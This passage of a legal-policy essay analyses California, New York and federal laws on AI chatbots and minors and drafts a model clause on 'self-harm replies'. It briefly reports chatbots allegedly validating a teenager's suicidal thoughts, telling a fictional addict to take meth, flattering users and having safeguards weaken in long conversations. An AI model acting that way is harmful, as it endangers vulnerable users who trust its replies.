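The enacted text of SB 243 does not contain the provision on undefined "rewarding" features that FIRE criticized. Only people injured by a violation can sue, and they can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. So a company that wanted to challenge the act in advance would struggle to find an official to sue, which may help explain why nobody seems to have done so.

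California has already replaced part of SB 243 with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The new law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters (2026). From July 2027, an operator must instead assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. The assessment must summarise any evaluation of each "covered harm", and independent auditors will check compliance. An earlier version would also have required the operator to ensure that its chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk of a covered harm" to a minor, but the final digest doesn't include that duty, so California, like Colorado, gave up a general standard in favour of procedures.

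The assessments resemble the reports on harm to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024. California's best answer is that each company assesses its own product, which is also the answer available for SB 53's risk summaries. It would not help that audit reports sent to the attorney general are confidential, since the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument. A separate measure in the same package limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), and such a limit is probably content-neutral.

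### AB 1064 and "not foreseeably capable"

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. The text in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. These included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, having erotic exchanges, and putting validation of the user's beliefs above "factual accuracy or the child's safety".

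The phrase "not foreseeably capable" concerns what a system might do, however rarely. Any developer of a language model can foresee that it will eventually encourage something on that list, so a chatbot that did so once in ten million replies would still fail. Taken literally, this is stricter than strict liability, which requires an actual bad reply. Newsom warned in his veto message that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products (California Legislature, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025).

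The warning was partly exaggerated. The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that remembered earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asked unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and sustained a dialogue about personal matters. A company could have avoided the definition by turning off any one of these features for children. Still, the definition was unclear enough that many companies might have chosen to exclude minors.

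The Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the trade groups that sued over Texas's HB 18, made the best vagueness objection. It argued that weight-loss tips help most people but may encourage an eating disorder that the system has no information about. This objection repeats Judge Brooks's reasoning about Arkansas's Act 901, the social media law he blocked. The association also asked how a chatbot should put accuracy first when a seven-year-old asks about Santa Claus.

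"Encouraging" self-harm is a more familiar phrase, but courts have disagreed about punishing it. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The Minnesota Supreme Court held in 2014 that the state could not punish him for "encouraging" or "advising" suicide, because those words covered too much protected speech. It upheld the ban on "assisting" suicide, which it read to include giving instructions to a particular person. Massachusetts's highest court came closer to accepting punishment for encouragement in 2019, when it upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with a suicide attempt. Both defendants knew whom they were addressing, but together the cases suggest that a ban on instructions is legally safer than a ban on encouragement, and that a ban on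 pressuring a person known to be suicidal falls somewhere in between.

### New York's twelve features

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids "unsafe AI companion features" for minors and lists twelve such features. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it.

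The act calls the twelve design features, which suggests a product rule, but nine of them consist of generating outputs of a certain kind. A court would probably disregard that label. The definition of a covered chatbot is also very broad and includes any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in writing or speech. It therefore covers general-purpose chatbots, and the exemptions for customer service, research and technical assistance apply only if the system cannot respond on other topics.

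Some items are easy to defend. A ban on telling a child that the chatbot is human prevents a false statement about the product, and even Barthold would let a state forbid chatbots from falsely claiming a professional licence. But the ban on claiming to be human also extends to any suggestion that the chatbot is a fictional character that is "alive", which would cover the dragon in a child's adventure story.

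The ban on outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" is much weaker. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) forbade only outputs that "prioritize" flattery over the user's safety. The final text dropped the comparison, so it is unclear whether a chatbot may call a 14-year-old's essay excellent. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The act doesn't define that boundary. "Flattery" is close to "annoying" in *Coates*, since people disagree about when praise becomes excessive.

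The ban on "personal opinions" is clearer, but it prohibits a good deal of harmless speech. If a 17-year-old asks which of two poems is better, the chatbot may summarize what critics think but may not state a preference.

Another item forbids outputs that contain "endorsement or promotion of, or which facilitate" suicide, self-harm, disordered eating and drug abuse. "Promotion" and "facilitate" are close to Texas's "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates", which a trial court twice found vague. The Fifth Circuit blocked the Texas duty because of Section 230. That law probably does not protect text that a model writes, so New York would have to defend its wording. Under the Minnesota reasoning, "facilitate" has a better chance of surviving than "endorsement".

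The oddest provision bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental or physical health, or other personal matters, that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The rule is clear, and it prevents a company from exploiting a lonely child's confidences. But it has no exception for safety. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday night that he wants to die and asks about ropes on Tuesday evening, the chatbot is barred from using what he said on Monday. The legislature could fix this by adding a one-sentence safety exception.

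The act also lets the attorney general add any other feature that "simulates companionship" or is deceptive to minors. Deception covers outputs with a tendency to deceive "credulous and unthinking minors". The ordinance in *Coates* did not specify whose sensitivity mattered. New York's act does, but its standard is the most easily deceived child, so a developer must write every reply for that child.

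An operator can be liable without knowing that a user is a minor, even though the act defines "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be one. The operator escapes liability only if it lacks that knowledge and has also used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. An operator that has checked nobody's age therefore violates the law when its chatbot flatters a 40-year-old. An approved check protects the operator even if it mistakes a teenager for an adult. Taking every precaution against flattery is no defense if the chatbot flatters a user once.

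Adults who refuse an age check will get the children's version of the chatbot, without opinions or lasting memory. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld age checks for pornography, but it gives New York limited support because most of what the state keeps from minors is lawful for them to receive.

A challenger would have to act quickly. The effective date is only about nine weeks after the signing, and xAI lost its first requests for relief in Minnesota because it had waited almost three months.

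### The federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate friendship, companionship or therapy, for anyone under 18. It would also make it a crime, with fines of up to $100,000, to offer a chatbot knowing, or with "reckless disregard" for the fact, that it encourages, promotes or coerces suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. A similar crime covers chatbots that pose a risk of soliciting minors to engage in sexual conduct.

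The age limit resembles the social media laws that the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits let states enforce. But those laws limited access to social media accounts, while this one would bar minors from a whole kind of conversation, even if a parent consents.

The U.S. Supreme Court required recklessness in *Counterman*, but what a defendant must be reckless about matters just as much. Every developer knows that a general chatbot poses some risk of a sexual reply to a minor, so the sexual offence could cover all of them unless courts read "disregard" to exclude companies that take precautions. The suicide offence is narrower because it depends on what the chatbot does, but "promotes" raises the same difficulty as in Texas. Courts would also apply the stricter vagueness test because the penalties are criminal.

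The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would regulate AI systems rather than their outputs by outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. A ban on building a system is less like a speech restriction than a ban on its outputs would be, although CDT and EFF would answer that choices made in training are expressive. The greater danger is probably vagueness. A company can calculate before training whether a model will meet SB 53's computing threshold, but it is harder to predict whether a model will have a trait defined by ability, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the ban would cover AI systems already in use.

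### Who shaped the texts

Common Sense Media, an advocacy group on children and technology, sponsored AB 1064 and helped write New York's law. CalMatters (2025) reported that the group switched its support from SB 243 to AB 1064 after changes to SB 243, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association went from opposing SB 243 to supporting it. The association praised the final bill for not creating "an overbroad ban on AI products". James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

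In 2026 both sides could also have taken the issue to voters. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed SB 1119 unless amended, but welcomed a bill as far better than the earlier proposed ballot initiatives because "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table" in the Legislature.

New York's bill came from Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who worked with Common Sense Media and the office of Attorney General Letitia James, according to the New York State Senate. James's office helped write a law that it alone enforces and can extend by regulation. This makes its power to add features harder to defend, although enforcers often advise on drafting and their experience is useful.

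The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill covered tutoring software, coding assistants and shopping tools. The Assembly still passed it unanimously in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

The original would have let injured users sue, presumed that a chatbot contributed to a self-inflicted injury it had encouraged, and forbidden chatbots to call themselves "I" or "me". All three provisions were removed. So was the item on "substantial physical harm to others", which was still in the New York State Assembly's *A. 10379--B* (2026). As a result, the final list has no item aimed at a chatbot that encourages a teenager to attack someone, which is a real gap. In a Texas lawsuit that California's legislative analysis describes, a chatbot allegedly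 told a 17-year-old who had complained about limits on his screen time that it was sometimes unsurprised when children killed their parents.

McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write the rules so as to "exempt some of their key products". Such exemptions are easy to find, but Google's role is less visible because the statutes don't record who asked for them. SB 243, for example, excludes voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response. That exclusion may be reasonable, since no one has linked speakers used for tasks like setting a timer to a suicide.

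An exemption can also weaken a law in court, as lighter treatment did for streaming services in Arkansas and for broadcasters in *Kohls v. Bonta*. A company that wins an exemption for its own product may therefore give a competitor an argument for striking down the whole statute. A legislature can reduce that danger by exempting a function, such as answering only questions about a customer's order, and recording why that function is less risky.

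| Text | Forbidden output | State of mind | Who is covered | Exemptions | Enforcer | Legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, enacted 2025 (SB 1119 deletes the duties on minors) | None directly; requires a protocol against suicide content. For minors, explicit images and replies telling them to have sex | None for the protocol; knowledge of age for the duties on minors | Operators of companion chatbots | Customer service and work tools, limited video-game characters, some voice assistants | People injured by a violation | None known |
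| California AB 1064, vetoed 2025 | Six behaviours, including encouraging self-harm and erotic exchanges | Foreseeable capability; no fault required | Operators offering companion chatbots to children | Customer service, tools solely for efficiency, research or technical help, internal business use | Attorney general; children harmed, or their parents | Never took effect |
| New York S. 9051-B, in force January 2027 | Twelve features, including flattery, opinions and promotion of self-harm | None as to the output; age checks required | Operators of nearly any conversational AI | Single-purpose customer service, efficiency, research or technical tools; internal business use | Attorney general | None known |
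| GUARD Act, as introduced in 2025 | Encouraging suicide, self-injury or imminent violence; sexual solicitation of minors; all AI companions for minors | Knowledge or recklessness for the crimes | Companies that design, develop or offer chatbots | Narrow-purpose chatbots | U.S. and state attorneys general | Not enacted |

### From "mental well-being" to a described reply

The following invented clause combines several of these weaknesses:

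> No developer shall offer a chatbot that it should know harms users' mental well-being.

Judge Brooks blocked Arkansas's "should have known" test, and the Ninth Circuit blocked California's rule on "materially detrimental" uses of children's data. This clause combines both standards. It also punishes a failure by banning the whole chatbot, so one harmful conversation could take a lawful product away from millions of users.

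The first step is to define the violation by the chatbot's output instead of the user's injury. A "self-harm reply" could mean one that gives the user instructions for suicide or self-injury, tells the user to attempt either, or approves a plan the user has described for either. A developer can then recognise a forbidden reply by reading it, without guessing how a particular reader will respond. This removes the main fault that Brooks found in Arkansas's section 1502.

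The definition avoids "promotes" and "encourages". It puts instructions first because the Minnesota decision gives them the most support. It lists the three kinds of reply separately so that a court could strike one and leave the others. The words "tells the user to" follow SB 243's "directly stating".

Naming the output makes the clause clearer, but it also makes it more obvious that the clause restricts speech by its content. The Arkansas section that Brooks thought clear but probably unconstitutional also restricted speech by its content. To defend the clause, a state would need the kind of evidence that Arkansas failed to offer.

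The redrafted clause covers much less. It no longer applies to a chatbot that reinforces a delusion, isolates a teenager from his family or encourages an eating disorder. It would not have covered the example that California's legislators took from a research experiment, in which a chatbot told a fictional recovering addict named Pedro to take "a small hit of meth" to get through the week. It might not cover Sewell Setzer's last exchange either, because the character asked him to come home to her without describing a plan or mentioning suicide.

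### What the developer must do and know

The ban beginning "No developer shall offer" can be redrafted as a duty to test for self-harm replies, before release and every three months afterwards, and to take reasonable measures against any faults found. The developer would then not have to withdraw a chatbot because of one bad reply. This answers Newsom's objection to AB 1064 and the concern in *Smith v. California* that sellers would clear their shelves to be safe.

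The testing duty differs from the assessments that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024 because the legislature has already defined the replies, so the company does not have to decide which lawful speech is harmful. An earlier version of SB 1119 took a similar approach. It would have required a protocol to reduce "any material risk" that a chatbot would generate a statement promoting suicide or self-harm to a child, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*.

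The clause still needs a state-of-mind requirement. "Should know" is a negligence standard, and *Counterman* suggests a recklessness standard for speech, at least in criminal cases. The invented clause on undressing images, written after Minnesota's HF 1606, has a workable version. It makes the developer liable only if it knows of a particular fault and does not deal with it in time, and it treats conscious disregard of a substantial risk of a fault as knowledge.

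AB 1064's findings describe a fault of this kind. They state that safety measures work less well in long conversations and when users express distress indirectly, and that industry statements have confirmed this. A company that knows its safeguards weaken after several hours of conversation would have to act on that knowledge. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who talked to ChatGPT over several months, is suing OpenAI. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help.

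The knowledge requirement leaves out users hurt before anyone finds a fault, and users who receive a rare reply that fits no pattern. A developer with poor tests would also find fewer faults than one with good tests. Quarterly testing narrows that difference but doesn't remove it, because each developer designs its own tests.

### Exemptions and enforcement

Without exemptions, "instructions for suicide" would cover a toxicology lesson, and "tells the user to" would cover a villain's line in an interactive story. The drafter can exempt instructions, fiction and role-play until the user has said that they are considering suicide or self-injury, a statement the system can observe. The props maker and the novelist in Brooks's noose example can then get their answers, and a court applying *Moody v. NetChoice* would count fewer unlawful applications.

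Some states allow doctors to help terminally ill patients die, so the clause must also exempt information about the practice. Another sentence makes clear that a developer need not end a conversation or refuse to discuss suicidal feelings, because FIRE and Barthold fear that abrupt refusals would result.

These exemptions fail when a suicidal user presents their own thoughts as fiction or speaks only through a character, as Setzer did when he told his chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. The system may be unable to tell whether the thoughts are the user's or the character's. New York's memory rule would also stop the chatbot from using a disclosure a minor made the day before.

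The last change limits private suits to injured users and their families, and recovery to actual losses, to avoid the open-ended lawsuits that Judge Mendez criticised in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The attorney general can seek penalties, but needs a court's permission to demand anything beyond test results, a safeguard that Vermont's dumpster-video case supports. The safeguard matters less for suicide, where officials have little political reason to pick targets, but a clause should be safe to copy into laws on more contested subjects.

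Under this limit, a user who followed no advice but spent weeks in danger gets nothing. Families also have to prove that the reply contributed to the death. New York's original bill would have eased that burden by presuming it. A legislature might reasonably restore the presumption for private suits, since the company holds most of the evidence.

### The finished clause and what remains to attack

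> (1) A "self-harm reply" is a chatbot reply that (a) gives the user instructions for suicide or self-injury, (b) tells the user to attempt either, or (c) approves a plan for either that the user has described.
>
> (2) A developer that offers a chatbot to the public shall test it for self-harm replies before release and every three months afterwards, in both short and long conversations.
>
> (3) A developer that knows of a fault shall take reasonable measures to correct it within ten days. A fault is a feature, phrasing or kind of conversation that repeatedly leads to self-harm replies. A developer that consciously disregards a substantial risk that a fault exists is treated as knowing of it. Knowing that the chatbot sometimes gives self-harm replies is not, by itself, knowing of a fault.
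>
> (4) Instructions, fiction and role-play are self-harm replies only if the user has told the chatbot that they are considering suicide or self-injury, in the current conversation or in an earlier one that the chatbot may lawfully use. Information about medical aid in dying is not a self-harm reply where such aid is lawful. This section does not require a developer to end a conversation or to refuse to discuss suicidal feelings.
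>
> (5) The attorney general may seek a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for each required test that a developer fails to run, and for each day after the deadline in subsection (3) that it has not taken reasonable measures. The attorney general shall obtain a court's permission before demanding documents other than test results.
>
> (6) A user injured by a self-harm reply may recover actual losses from a developer whose violation of this section contributed to the injury. If the user has died, the user's family may recover them. Nobody else may sue under this section. This section does not limit claims under other laws.
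>
> (7) If a court strikes down any part of this section, the rest remains in force.

Free-speech lawyers would challenge item (1)(c). A friend who tells a dying man that his choice is understandable commits no crime in most places, and the Minnesota court struck the word "encourages" partly to protect such conversations. If a chatbot's replies are speech, the state must show that referring the user to a crisis line would not work nearly as well. They could add that the clause doesn't penalize refusing too much, so a nervous developer may still have its chatbot end the conversation despite subsection (4). The challenge has a fair chance of succeeding where the chatbot expresses approval, a smaller chance where it directly urges the user, and probably the smallest where it gives instructions.

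Lawyers who see chatbots as products would object that the clause covers only one injury and excuses a company that was careless about it. Existing law may already do more. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer-protection statutes, alleging that its chatbot harmed children and deceived adults, as Levy reported. The clause preserves such claims, but a company sued for negligence would tell the jury that it had run every required test and met every deadline. Jurors may take that as evidence of reasonable care even if the company could easily have done more.

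Supporters of procedural laws would point out that a judge still has to read private conversations and decide whether a reply "approves" a plan, a judgement their approach avoids. They would keep subsection (2), add a duty to publish the results and drop most of the rest. Their version would be easier to defend in court, but a company could publish a test showing that its chatbot gives instructions to suicidal users and lawfully leave the chatbot unchanged.
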